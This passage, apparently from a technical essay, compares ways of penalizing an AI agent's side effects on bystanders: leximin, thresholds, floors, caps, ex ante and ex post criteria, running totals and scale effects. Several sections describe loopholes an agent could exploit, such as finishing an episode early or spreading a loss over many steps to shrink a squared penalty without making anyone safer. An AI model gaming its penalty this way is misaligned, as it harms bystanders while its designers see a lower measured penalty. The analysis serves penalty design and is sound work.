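If the worst-off person will have 10 whatever the agent does, maximin ranks leaving two other people with 20 each the same as leaving them with 60 each. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Summing losses raised to a very high power does much the same without a separate rule, because equal largest losses cancel when the agent compares two sums.

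Leximin does not prevent one person's interests from dominating everyone else's. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne point out in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* that it favours even a very small benefit to a worse-off person over very large benefits to better-off people. For example, it ranks well-being levels of 10.1, 11 and 11 above levels of 10, 60 and 60.

A rule that Williams and Cookson proposed in 2000 for two people limits this priority with a threshold Δ, as Chen and Hooker explain:

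F(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ if |u₁ − u₂| ≥ Δ

F(u₁, u₂) = 2·min(u₁, u₂) + Δ otherwise

The extra Δ in the second line keeps the value from jumping at the threshold between the two rules. If Ann bears the burden, she and Ben end up with 80 and 10. If Ben bears it, they end up with 100 and 5. At Δ = 50, both gaps exceed the threshold, so the agent compares the sums, 90 and 105, and burdens Ben. At Δ = 100, both gaps are below the threshold, so the agent compares 120 and 110 and burdens Ann. Its choice switches at Δ = 85.

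Chen and Hooker end the priority for the worst-off person when the gap between that person and others is wide. They argue that the neediest deserve some priority, but that others should not have to make unlimited sacrifices for them. In a hospital, for example, a patient's health may reach a point where any further improvement requires an extraordinary sacrifice from somebody else.

Hooker and Williams extended the rule to n people in 2012. If m is the lowest level of welfare, their function is

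F = (n − 1)Δ + n·m + Σ max(0, uᵢ − m − Δ).

It treats everyone within Δ of the lowest level as if they were at that level, and it adds up the others in full. In the running example, action A has a value of 5,900 + 99Δ, and B has a value of 5,950 as long as Δ is at most 50, so the agent chooses A once Δ exceeds about 0.51. More generally, the agent will take x from each of the hundred people to save one of them from losing 50 if x is below 0.5 + 0.99Δ. With Δ = 10, it will take at most about 10.4 from each. Δ therefore limits how much the agent will take from each person to protect one of them, which gives a designer a more concrete quantity to set than α.

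The function has a serious flaw as a guide to side effects. At Δ = 5, it ranks taking 1 unit from one of the hundred people the same as taking 1 unit from all of them, because in both cases the lowest level is 59 and everybody is within 5 of it. It can also violate the Pigou–Dalton principle when there are three or more people. With Δ = 3, levels of 0, 1 and 5 have a value of 8. If the person with 5 gives one unit to the person with 1, the value drops to 7.

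Chen and Hooker repair the first defect by maximising a sequence of functions. The function above comes first and settles the lowest level. The next function holds that level fixed and gives extra weight to the second-lowest person. The process continues until the next person up is more than Δ above the bottom, after which the agent maximises the sum. With Δ = 0 this is the utilitarian rule, and with a large enough Δ it is leximin. The method can still violate Pigou–Dalton, but it satisfies a weaker condition for transfers that take equal amounts from everyone above one level and give equal amounts to everyone below another. On problems about health budgets and disaster shelters, solving took at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ.

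### Ignoring small losses and capping large ones

A simpler way to deal with headaches is to set a floor f and count only the part of each loss above it, replacing ℓ with max(0, ℓ − f), which is still convex. With f = 2, the penalty is 0 for action A and 48 for action B, so no number of people who lose 1 can outweigh the person who loses 50. The floor also suppresses false alarms from noise in the estimates.

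The drawback of this floor is that the penalty ignores losses of up to 2, so the agent would take 2 units from everyone on Earth for the slightest gain in task reward. Fleurbaey and Tungodden's result does not rule out such a penalty, because the penalty violates the result's condition that an outcome is worse if everybody is worse off. The floor also does not stop all small losses from adding up. If people who have already lost 10 each lose another 0.1, those losses count in full because each person's total is already above the floor.

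F. M. Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, which Tomlin discusses, disregards small losses only when much more is at stake for somebody else. A sore throat would still count if nothing worse competed with it. But a loss's relevance again depends on the losses it competes with, so the inconsistencies return.

A hard cap forbids any action that makes a bystander lose more than some amount C. If C = 20, the agent cannot choose B. Among the permitted actions, an additive penalty still counts only the total loss, so the agent would take 20 from one person rather than 0.21 from each of a hundred, which totals 21. A designer can avoid that by combining the cap with a convex cost. If the baseline is the initial state and somebody is bound to lose more than C, the cap may also rule out every option, including inaction, and the agent then needs a fallback.

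The next table compares the rules when everyone starts at 60 and the agent can either burden the whole group or make one member lose 50.

| Rule | 100 people lose 1 | 100 people lose 49 | A million lose 1 | A million lose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | burdens one | burdens one | burdens one | burdens one |
| Squared losses | burdens all | burdens one | burdens one | burdens one |
| Leximin | burdens all | burdens all | burdens all | burdens all |
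| Hooker–Williams, Δ = 5 | burdens all | burdens one | burdens all | burdens all |
| Floor of 2, then plain sum | burdens all | burdens one | burdens all | burdens one |
| Cap of 20, then plain sum | burdens all | neither allowed | burdens all | burdens all |

### A cap as extra weight

A cap on losses is the same as a minimum level of welfare for each bystander, and such a minimum is closely connected to weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study an AI system whose choices affect many people. They measure each person's welfare against a baseline in which the system picks between two options at random, and maximise a weighted sum of welfare, subject to a minimum for everyone. Assuming that a person's welfare is linear in a fixed set of features of the options, they prove that the achievable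 outcomes form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable.

As a result, the best outcome that respects the minimums also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which person n's weight is wₙ + ηₙ instead of wₙ. The extra weight ηₙ is never negative, and it is zero for anyone whose welfare ends up above their minimum. Setting a minimum for everyone also protects people whom a designer might overlook when setting weights by hand, because the extra weight goes to whoever would otherwise fall below their minimum.

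In the running example, suppose the agent can mix the two actions, following B to a degree x between 0 and 1. The person at risk loses 1 + 49x, and the total loss is 100 − 50x, so without a cap the agent sets x = 1. A cap of 20 on her loss stops it at x = 19/49, or about 0.39. The corresponding extra weight on her loss is 50/49, so each unit she loses counts about 2.02 times as much as a unit lost by anyone else. At this weight, the agent is indifferent between all the mixtures. With slightly less it would choose pure B, and with slightly more pure A, so it still needs the cap to settle on x = 19/49.

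Maximin is the case in which the designer sets everyone's minimum as high as the worst-off person's welfare can go. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raising the minimums can only lower the best achievable sum, and that each further rise lowers it by at least as much as the one before. They also tested the method on the preferences of 2,387 people who compared responses from language models. When the system maximised the plain sum of welfare, some people fared worse than under random choice. Harm-bounded versions kept everyone above the chosen minimum, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute this fall to a small number of people whose minimums were binding, and whose protection considerably reduced everyone else's welfare.

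## Uncertain losses and losses that build up over time

In the running example, action B makes a known bystander lose 50 units. Suppose the agent could instead run a lottery in which one of the hundred bystanders, chosen at random, loses 50 units. Each person then has a 1 per cent risk and an expected loss of 0.5 units. If the designer squares these expected losses and adds them, the penalty for the lottery is 100 × 0.5² = 25. If she squares the actual losses and then takes the expectation, the penalty is 2,500, because someone loses 50 units whatever the draw. The penalty for action B is 2,500 under either method.

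Welfare economists call the calculation *ex ante* if it transforms each person's expected loss, and *ex post* if it transforms the losses that occur and then averages over the possible outcomes. A plain sum gives the same answer both ways. For squares, the difference is the variance of each person's loss:

E[ℓ²] = (E[ℓ])² + Var(ℓ)

Each person's loss in the lottery has a variance of 24.75, and the hundred variances add up to the 2,475 difference between the ex post and ex ante figures. For any convex cost, the ex post figure is at least as high as the ex ante one.

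| Option | Expected total loss | Sum of squared expected losses | Expected sum of squares | Expected M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A: everyone loses 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Action B: a known person loses 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Lottery: one person at random loses 50 | 50 | 25 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Shared risk: 1 per cent chance that all hundred lose 50 | 50 | 25 | 2,500 | 0.5 |

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

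The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if three plausible conditions hold: individuals rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, society does too, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. A weighted sum is linear in each person's utility, so a designer who measures welfare by those utilities and still wants to curve the penalty must give up one of the conditions.

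Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the condition that society should follow expected utility. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, he thought it better to toss a coin than to simply give it to one of them. A society that maximises expected utility, and is indifferent to which of them gets it, has no reason to toss the coin. An ex ante penalty fits Diamond's view, since it is 25 for the lottery and 2,500 for choosing the victim. An ex post penalty is 2,500 for both, so the agent gains nothing by being fair.

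But the ex ante penalty is also lower for the lottery (25) than for action A (100). Whoever the draw picks, the penalty for the result will be 2,500, so the agent knows in advance that it will rank every possible result of the lottery below A. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that one should decide as one would with full information. An agent using the ex ante penalty violates this principle, because it chooses the lottery even though it knows it would choose A with full information.

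The agent's preferences also change after the draw. Going ahead now carries a penalty of 2,500 and drawing again carries a penalty of 25, so at λ = 1 the agent would give up almost 2,475 units of task reward for another draw, and after that draw it would want another. Mark Machina replied in 1989 that past risks can still count. A mother who has tossed a coin to decide which child gets a treat has no reason to toss it again. An agent that kept a record of the risks each person had already run could likewise accept the first draw, but it would still have preferred the lottery to A.

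With the ex post penalty, the agent chooses A over the lottery, although everyone's expected loss is 1 under A and only 0.5 under the lottery. If the welfare scale already reflects people's attitudes to risk, all hundred would prefer the lottery, and the agent overrides their preference. The same conflict arose over Cathy's move to the suburb. Matthew Adler, who defends applying the prioritarian transform to outcomes, accepts this drawback.

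Fleurbaey proposed a compromise in 2010, which is to compute the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome and then take the expectation. The last column of the table applies this to losses. With a single bystander, M₂ is simply her loss, so the agent follows her expected loss and doesn't overrule her. It also prefers the shared risk to action A, because everyone's expected loss is lower and no outcome leaves one person worse off than another. (A planner who dreads catastrophes might disagree.)

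The drawback is that a choice can now depend on people it does not affect. With logarithms, Fleurbaey's rule moves Cathy to the suburb if she is the only person considered, since her expected welfare is slightly higher there. If we also consider a stranger whose welfare is the same wherever Cathy lives, the equivalent for the pair is the square root of the product of their welfare levels. The agent therefore compares the average square root of Cathy's welfare, which is 7.00 in the city and 6.92 in the suburb, and chooses the city.

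For a penalty meant to prevent ruin, the ex post sum seems the safer default. The ex ante sum barely penalizes ruin when the victim could be anyone in a large group. For a lottery in which one random bystander loses 50, the ex ante sum is 25 with a hundred bystanders but only 0.0025 with a million.

### Losses measured on average or case by case

Even an agent that simply adds up losses must choose whether to average over outcomes before or after calculating each loss, because the loss formula, max(0, b − v), is convex. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise or lower a bystander's welfare by 50 from the baseline. If the agent averages her welfare first, the result equals the baseline, so her loss is zero. If it calculates her loss in each outcome first, the losses are 0 and 50, so her expected loss is 25.

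In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure the shortfall case by case and subtract λ times the expected harm from expected utility. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent, so neither leaves patients worse off on average. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have survived without it, so it harms 10 per cent of all patients, while the first harms nobody.

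We can't work out that 10 per cent from a table of survival rates, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. An agent needs a causal model to work out what would otherwise have happened to the people it affected. In a simulator, the designer can approximate this by running the simulation twice with the same random events, once with the agent acting and once without.

*Quantifying Harm* replaces the default action with a *default utility* d, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. If an act causes outcome o, and an alternative would have led to o′, Beckers and colleagues define the harm as

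max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

taking the largest such value over the alternatives. The minimum keeps the agent from having to answer for what it could not have provided. In their example, a waiter expects a 20-dollar tip, but Alice has only 5 dollars with her. If she leaves 1 dollar, the harm corresponds to the 4 dollars she kept, not to the 19 he missed.

Under uncertainty, the choice of default can determine which option has the lower expected harm. Medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery gives her 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it kills her. With a 10 per cent risk of death, surgery has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.5. But if she has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, surgery has an expected harm of 0.05 and the medication has none, because only outcomes below the default count towards harm. If the default is full health, surgery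 has the lower expected harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, welcome this flexibility because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may just be disagreeing about the default.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm. They also compare the treatments with each other and take a cure as the default. This gives harm rates of 20 per cent for the deadly treatment and 16 per cent for the milder one, because the deadly treatment would have saved some of the patients the milder one fails. Their objection matters less for bystanders, since the task reward, not the side-effect penalty, accounts for the benefits of acting.

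### One group, and small risks

Suppose a policy harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 by one unit each. Beckers and colleagues note that we would feel quite differently if all 1,000 came from one identifiable population, such as poor African-Americans, than if they had been picked at random. A convex cost on individual losses gives the same total in both cases, however strong the curvature. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm in a group on a predefined list exceeds the population average by more than a threshold. The list can include very small groups, even single people.

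In the running example, with a threshold of 10, the fixed penalty applies to action B because the victim's harm is 50 and the average is 0.5. The agent then chooses A if the fixed penalty is more than 50. The penalty does not apply to the lottery, because the rule compares expected harms and everyone's expected harm is 0.5. If every option singles out some group, the fixed penalty applies to all of them and cancels, so the agent compares only plain sums.

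Beckers and colleagues also discuss *probability weighting*, which they take from Hoda Heidari and co-authors. If a policy gives person i a probability pᵢ of losing one unit, its weighted harm is

w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ)

where w converts each probability into the weight that people seem to give it. Setting w(p) = p² reproduces the ex ante sum of squares. Heidari and co-authors instead use a function that overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, which fits a number of policies that governments adopt.

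Overweighting small probabilities does not fit Diamond's coin. If people treat a risk of 1 per cent as if it were 4 per cent, a lottery that picks one victim from a hundred people has a weighted harm of 4, while harm to a known victim has a weight of 1. The lottery looks four times worse, although psychologists find that people are especially troubled when one victim bears all the risk. To favour the lottery, w must underweight small probabilities, and Beckers and colleagues think people sometimes underweight them. In their example, people drive at the speed limit although driving at 80 per cent of it would halve a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

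Beckers and colleagues use the same idea to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million one-in-a-million risks of death, since people accept that risk when they drive out to buy headache pills. But the same risks seem worse than one death if they come from a poisonous gas. Beckers and colleagues deny that these rankings form a circle, because people ignore the risk of driving and exaggerate the risk of gas.

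This is a plausible psychological explanation, but it's a poor reason to build the weights into a machine. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result. If a carmaker sets w to zero for one-in-a-million risks, it will let its cars drive at the limit and should expect about ten deaths over ten million trips instead of five.

### Value functions are already averages

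Alamdari and colleagues use a value function V(s′) for each bystander. This is an expected return, so it already averages over what may happen to her later. Squaring the fall in V therefore squares her expected loss, which is an ex ante calculation.

Strictly, the penalty is ex ante only for chance events after the agent's episode ends. The agent maximises the expectation of its final reward, so it treats chance events during the episode ex post. Suppose a robot leaves a loose cable across a corridor, and one of a hundred visitors will trip over it and lose 50. If the accident happens before the robot finishes, one visitor's value has dropped by 50, and the squared penalty is 2,500. If the robot finishes first, each visitor's value has dropped by 0.5, and the penalty is 25. A learning agent will therefore learn to finish early, which reduces the penalty without making the visitors any safer.

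The designer can avoid this by training a separate predictor of the expected squared loss, or by estimating the whole distribution of each bystander's return. The average, V, isn't enough because it is the same for a visitor who will certainly lose 0.5 and one with a 1 per cent risk of losing 50.

### Spreading a loss over many steps

The order of calculation also matters when losses accumulate. If a bystander loses 10 units at once, the squared penalty is 100. If she loses 1 unit in each of ten steps and the penalty is calculated separately for each step, the total is 10. In general, splitting a loss L into m equal steps reduces the squared penalty from L² to L²/m. In the running example, an agent that takes the 50 units of action B from its victim one at a time incurs a penalty of 50, less than the 100 for action A. B has the lower penalty whenever its loss is split into more than 25 equal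 steps.

As the steps get smaller, the penalty falls towards zero with a power cost, but only towards the sum of the losses with an exponential cost. That smaller fall is still enough to remove the protection. At κ = 0.1, the exponential penalty is 52.6 for taking 50 units in fifty steps, 105.2 for action A and 1,474 for taking all 50 units at once.

The agent doesn't have to look for this loophole. A designer who computes a penalty at every step, perhaps with the stepwise baseline, creates it by squaring each penalty. The total penalty then depends on how often the controller acts. If a robot harms someone at a steady rate and an upgrade lets it act ten times as often, its total squared penalty drops to a tenth. Slower harm may be easier to bear, for instance if the person recovers in between, but the measured losses should then reflect that.

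The logarithmic penalty avoids this problem if each step is measured from what the person has left. Falling from 60 to 10 one unit at a time then gives a total penalty of log(60/59) + log(59/58) + … + log(11/10) = log(60/10) = 1.79, the same as for a single fall. If the designer resets the starting point to 60 at every step, the total is only 0.84, about half the penalty for action A.

### Why the best action depends on the past

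The obvious remedy is to apply φ to each person's total loss. But standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the score is a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current step. The value of a state can then satisfy the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over actions of E[r + γV(s′)],

which lets the algorithm choose well from here on without knowing how it got here. A curved total breaks this. Suppose a short cut earns 20 and costs Ann one unit. If she has lost nothing so far, the unit adds 1 to her squared total and the agent should take the short cut. If she has already lost 30, it adds 61 and the agent should not, even though the agent is standing in the same place with the same options.

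*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which one of two parties, chosen at random, receives 4 units, and the agent then decides which party gets another 4. The agent's score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first gift scores 4 every time, while one that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. The gap can grow with the number of people. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) shows that in a similar problem with n users, an agent without memory can achieve an expected Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the users' returns) of at most 1/n, while one with memory achieves 1.

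If the agent's final state shows how everyone has fared, a penalty applied at the end of the episode, like the one in *Be Considerate*, needs no extra memory. But it misses harm that has left no trace by then, such as pain that has passed.

### Keeping a running total

The general solution is to add each bystander's accumulated loss to the state, so that "in the corridor, Ann has lost 30" and "in the corridor, Ann has lost nothing" become different states. The agent could then pay for the transformed totals at the end. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give a more immediate signal by charging each step for the increase it causes. For losses, with L as the person's total so far and ℓ as the new loss, the charge is

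φ(L + ℓ) − φ(L).

With a squared penalty, ten successive losses of 1 are then penalized by 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. These total 100, the same as for a single loss of 10, so spreading the harm over time no longer reduces the total penalty. The score is also an ordinary sum of rewards again, so the algorithm can use the Bellman equation.

The sum is exact only without discounting, and Kim and colleagues do not include discounting. With γ = 0.9, the ten charges have a discounted value of 54, so an agent that discounts future charges at this rate would again prefer to spread the loss over time than inflict it all at once.

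Tracking each person's accumulated loss takes a lot of memory when there are many bystanders. If the agent records losses in whole units from 0 to 50, there are 51² = 2,601 possible combinations of totals for two people and about 345 million for five. A designer can use a neural network instead of a table that covers every combination, but this gives up most guarantees about the result.

The agent must also keep measuring losses after training. Vamplew and Foale point out that an ordinary agent with a fixed policy no longer needs its rewards once it is in use, but an agent that keeps running totals does. Robotics laboratories often compute rewards with motion-capture systems or thermal cameras, which a household would not have. Vamplew and Foale suggest predicting the rewards with a learned model instead, but such a model hides which party received more. In their example, it predicts (2,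 2) when the true rewards are (4, 0) or (0, 4), so an agent trained on true rewards again averages 2. An agent trained on the model's predictions from the start learns to take a safer route that gives both parties 3.

Resetting totals at the end of each episode leaves the same loophole open across episodes. A delivery robot that causes the same neighbour to lose one unit in each of fifty daily episodes receives a total squared penalty of 50, whereas squaring her total loss of 50 units would give 2,500. Fan and colleagues give the milder example of a shopping assistant that should remember whose favourite dessert it bought in previous weeks.

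### Expected scalarised return and scalarised expected return

Reinforcement learning researchers call the ex post criterion, E[u(R)], the *expected scalarised return* and the ex ante criterion, u(E[R]), the *scalarised expected return*. Here R is the vector of everybody's total returns, and u is the function that combines them into a single number.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with three actions that affect two parties, scored by the product of the parties' returns (the Nash product). Two of the actions favour opposite parties and score 9 each, and the third scores 16. Under expected scalarised return, the agent should choose the third action. Under scalarised expected return, it should toss a coin between the first two, because the parties' expected returns then have a product of 25, even though the actual returns will have a product of 9 whichever way the coin lands.

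Vamplew and Foale recommend the ex ante criterion when the agent will run its policy many times and the trade-off matters over all the runs, and the ex post criterion when each run matters by itself. For side effects, it also matters whether each run affects the same people. If the lottery runs N times over the same hundred people and the designer squares each person's total loss, the ex post cost is 1 + 99/N times the ex ante cost. The ratio is 100 for one run, about 2 for a hundred runs and 1.01 for ten thousand. The choice of criterion hardly matters over many runs because each person's luck evens out. If every run affects new people, the ratio stays at 100.

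Fan and colleagues choose the ex post criterion to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead for maximising the welfare of expected returns, on the grounds that maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness when the welfare function is nonlinear. This argument is weak, because nonlinearity is why the two criteria differ and doesn't favour either one. Their method keeps a trained policy fixed and adjusts its action probabilities with scores from a second network, which takes everyone's running totals as input. It also requires each party's reward to be observable while the policy is in use.

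### Algorithms and their guarantees

The ex ante criterion is easier to optimise. Each person's expected loss is the loss that each action causes her in each state, multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, summed over all states and actions. Expected losses are therefore linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex set. Computers are good at minimising a convex cost over a convex set, as long as there are not too many states.

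The ex post criterion is hard to optimize even when nothing is random. Fan and colleagues prove that when an agent hands out indivisible items one at a time, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible Nash welfare unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Minimizing the sum of squared losses is hard for a similar reason. If a robot must divide unpleasant chores between two people, the sum is lowest when their total burdens are as equal as possible. Deciding whether an exactly equal split exists is the partition problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

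Fan and colleagues' algorithm, *Welfare Q-learning*, is not optimal. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, the return the agent can expect after taking that action. Welfare Q-learning stores a vector instead, with one entry per person. To choose an action, it adds each action's vector to the returns people have already accumulated and picks the action whose total gives the highest welfare. The same method works for a penalty on squared losses, except that the agent picks the action with the lowest penalty. Suppose Ann would lose 5 more in total if the agent went left, and Ben would lose 8 if it went right. If neither has lost anything yet, the penalty is 25 for left and 64 for right, so the agent goes left. If Ann has already lost 20 and Ben has lost nothing, the penalty is 25² = 625 for left and 20² + 8² = 464 for right, so the agent goes right.

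Fan and colleagues prove that the table converges, but not that the resulting behaviour is optimal. Each entry predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and then ignored its running totals for the rest of the episode. Since the agent will keep using those totals, the entries are rough estimates of what it could achieve.

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2023; conference version 2025) give an algorithm that provably comes close to the best policy under the ex post criterion. It uses a Bellman equation extended to include the time and the accumulated rewards. The algorithm requires a smooth welfare function and a small, fixed number of people. Its running time is pseudopolynomial, so it can grow with the size of the numbers involved as well as with the number of states. They also show why reweighting people cannot replace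 a curved welfare function. If a taxi can give two neighbourhoods 3 and 0 rides, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, no fixed weights on the neighbourhoods make the balanced option come out best.

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works falls short of the best policy while it learns, and the accumulated shortfall is its *regret*. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2022) bounds the regret for minimum, Gini and Nash welfare, and proves that for Nash welfare no algorithm can avoid regret that grows exponentially with the number of people.

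*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a regret guarantee for concave functions of the visit frequencies, which is the ex ante case. After K rounds of learning, the agent picks one of its K policies at random. Because the function is concave, this mixture scores at least as well as the policies do on average. If each policy ruins a different bystander, the mixture scores much better than any single policy, even though one bystander is ruined whichever policy the agent picks. Under an ex post penalty, the mixture would score exactly the average of the policies' scores.

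The framework in *AETDICE* lets a designer use both criteria at once, with one transform inside the expectation and another outside. For example, she can raise each person's expected squared loss to the power 1.1 and add up the results. The penalty is then 100 for action A, 3,449 for the lottery and 5,467 for the known victim. The agent spreads the loss if it can and otherwise draws lots. After seeing the result, it would still sacrifice up to about 2,018 units of task reward for another draw at λ = 1, compared with 2,475 under the pure ex ante penalty. Kim and colleagues designed their algorithm to learn from recorded data, which suits side effects, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to harm real people before it learns the penalty for their losses.

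## How the scale of losses interacts with curvature

All the figures in the running example assume a scale for losses. The scale sets the size of a unit of loss, treats that unit as meaning the same for each of the hundred bystanders, and fixes how it compares with a unit of task reward. Under the plain sum, a mistake in the scale has a proportional effect, so if the agent records every loss at double its size, the penalty doubles. Curved penalties change more, and alpha-fair ones can change in the opposite direction.

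### New units for everybody

If the designer multiplies every loss by c, for example by switching from hours to minutes (c = 60), the sum of powers grows by a factor of c^p, because (cℓ)^p = c^p · ℓ^p. She then has to divide λ by c^p to keep the same balance between the penalty and the task reward. If she records losses in tenths of a unit, everyone loses 10 under action A instead of 1, and the sum of squares rises from 100 to 10,000. With a task reward of 200 and λ = 1, the value of A falls from 100 to −9,800, so the agent stays idle unless she lowers λ enough. Setting λ to 0.01 restores the original balance. At p = 4, she would need to set it to 0.0001.

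The mistake is easy to miss in testing, because the agent ranks A above B in either unit. A second effect doesn't show up in the running example because its small losses are exactly 1, and 1 to any power is 1. If the unit were twice as large, each small loss would be 0.5, and raising p from 1 to 4 would cut A's total from 50 to 6.25. Raising p shrinks the penalty for losses below one unit and increases it for losses above one unit, so the choice of unit helps determine which losses the agent treats lightly.

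Taking the p-th root removes most of this problem. If all losses are multiplied by c, the power mean M_p is also multiplied by c, so the designer divides λ by c whatever the value of p. Cousins values this property because it permits dimensional analysis. If losses are in dollars, so is the malfare, and λ is task reward per dollar lost. With the sum of squares, λ is task reward per squared dollar, which few people have intuitions about.

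With an exponential cost, new units also change the curvature, because cℓ appears in the exponent and c multiplies κ. No adjustment of λ can undo this. At κ = 0.1, action B costs 1,474, but if the designer records its loss as 500 tenths and leaves κ alone, the cost is about 5 × 10²². She has to divide κ by c as well, which gives

(e^((κ/c)·cℓ) − 1)/(κ/c) = c · (e^(κℓ) − 1)/κ.

The old cost comes back, multiplied by c, and dividing λ by c takes care of the rest.

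A value of κ is therefore meaningless without a unit. Horton and colleagues scale their inequality-aversion parameter by a factor that depends on the data. One factor that works is the sum of the losses divided by the sum of their squares, since multiplying every loss by c divides this factor by c. But the designer must compute the factor once and keep it, because recomputing it for each action weakens the curvature where the loss is most concentrated. With recomputing, κ would be 1 for A and 0.02 for B, the equally distributed equivalents would be 1 and 0.85, and the agent would choose B.

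### One person's units

Suppose the agent records only one bystander's losses at double size. A power cost with exponent p then multiplies her weight by 2^p, which is 2 at p = 1, 4 at p = 2 and 16 at p = 4. If the agent must choose between sparing her a loss of 10 and sparing each member of a group the same loss, at p = 4 it chooses the group only if the group has more than sixteen people. In a choice between two individuals, p makes no difference, because the agent always spares the person with the larger recorded loss. A designer who tests the agent only on pairs of people will therefore not see how much a higher p amplifies the scale error.

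Under an exponential cost, the distortion depends on how much she has lost. Doubling her scale multiplies the weight on her next true unit of loss by 2e^(κℓ). At κ = 0.1, this factor is about 5 if she has lost 10 and nearly 300 if she has lost 50.

Alamdari and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that different agents may earn rewards on very different scales. The caring coefficients could in principle correct for this, but the right values are hard to find. With a curved cost, the coefficient's position also matters. If a person's losses are k times too large, a coefficient inside φ has to be 1/k, but a coefficient in front of φ has to be 1/k^p, so a designer who puts the coefficients in front and changes p must change everyone's coefficients too.

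Alpha-fairness responds differently. If the agent multiplies one person's welfare by k, including her baseline, then g(ku) = k^(1−α) · g(u) whenever α is not 1, and her weight changes by k^(1−α). At α = 1 her weight stays the same, because the logarithmic penalty depends only on the share of her welfare that she loses. Doubling her scale therefore has these effects:

| α | Her weight changes by a factor of |
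|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 |

Above α = 1, inflated welfare makes a person look rich, and she loses priority. Take Ann, whom the agent would push from 100 to 80, and Ben, whom it would push from 10 to 5. At α = 0 the agent burdens Ben, but it spares him once it records his welfare at more than four times its size. At α = 2 it spares Ben to begin with, and it starts to burden him once it inflates his welfare more than fortyfold. (These results concern multiplication only. Adding a constant to someone's welfare flattens the transform even at α = 1.)

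### What the numbers have to mean

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) treat the choice of aggregate as depending on how utilities can be compared between people. They start from Gerard Debreu's theorem that a utility function can represent a person's preferences if they are complete, continuous and transitive. Any increasing transformation of that function represents the same preferences, so we can't tell from the preferences alone whether Ann's 20 units are more than Ben's 5. The information an aggregate may legitimately use therefore depends on what else the designer believes about the numbers, and the formulas can be used to check which rules still rank outcomes the same way after a given transformation.

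| If this rewriting of welfare must not affect choices | this rule qualifies |
|---|---|
| The same increasing function for everybody | Maximin |
| The same multiple for everybody, plus a separate constant for each person | Plain sum |
| A separate positive multiple for each person | Nash product |
| The same positive multiple for everybody | Every alpha-fair function |

Values of α strictly between 0 and 1, and finite values above 1, need the strongest assumptions, which are that everyone's welfare has a common unit and a common zero. The Nash product (α = 1) does not need the common unit, but each person's welfare still needs its own meaningful zero.

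The zero point for losses is the baseline, but every convex cost also needs a common unit for different people's losses. A designer who doesn't know how Ann's units relate to Ben's can instead use logarithms of welfare, because changing one person's unit doesn't change how the sum of logarithms ranks outcomes. The product of everyone's losses also gives a ranking that doesn't depend on each person's unit, but it is zero as soon as one bystander is unharmed, and it belongs to the power means with p below 1, which favour concentrating losses.

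### A growing crowd

More bystanders can also upset the balance between the penalty and the task. The next table compares crowds of 100 and 10,000 at p = 2. The last row takes the square root of the sum without averaging first.

| Penalty | One person loses 50: crowd of 100 / 10,000 | Everyone loses 1: crowd of 100 / 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2,500 / 2,500 | 100 / 10,000 |
| Average of squares | 25 / 0.25 | 1 / 1 |
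| Power mean M₂ | 5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 |
| Root of the sum of squares | 50 / 50 | 10 / 100 |

A designer who averages squared losses over n people can recover their sum exactly by multiplying λ by n. No single multiplier works for M_p. She would have to multiply λ by n^(1/p) to keep the penalty for a single victim constant, but by n to keep the penalty per head constant when the agent harms everyone.

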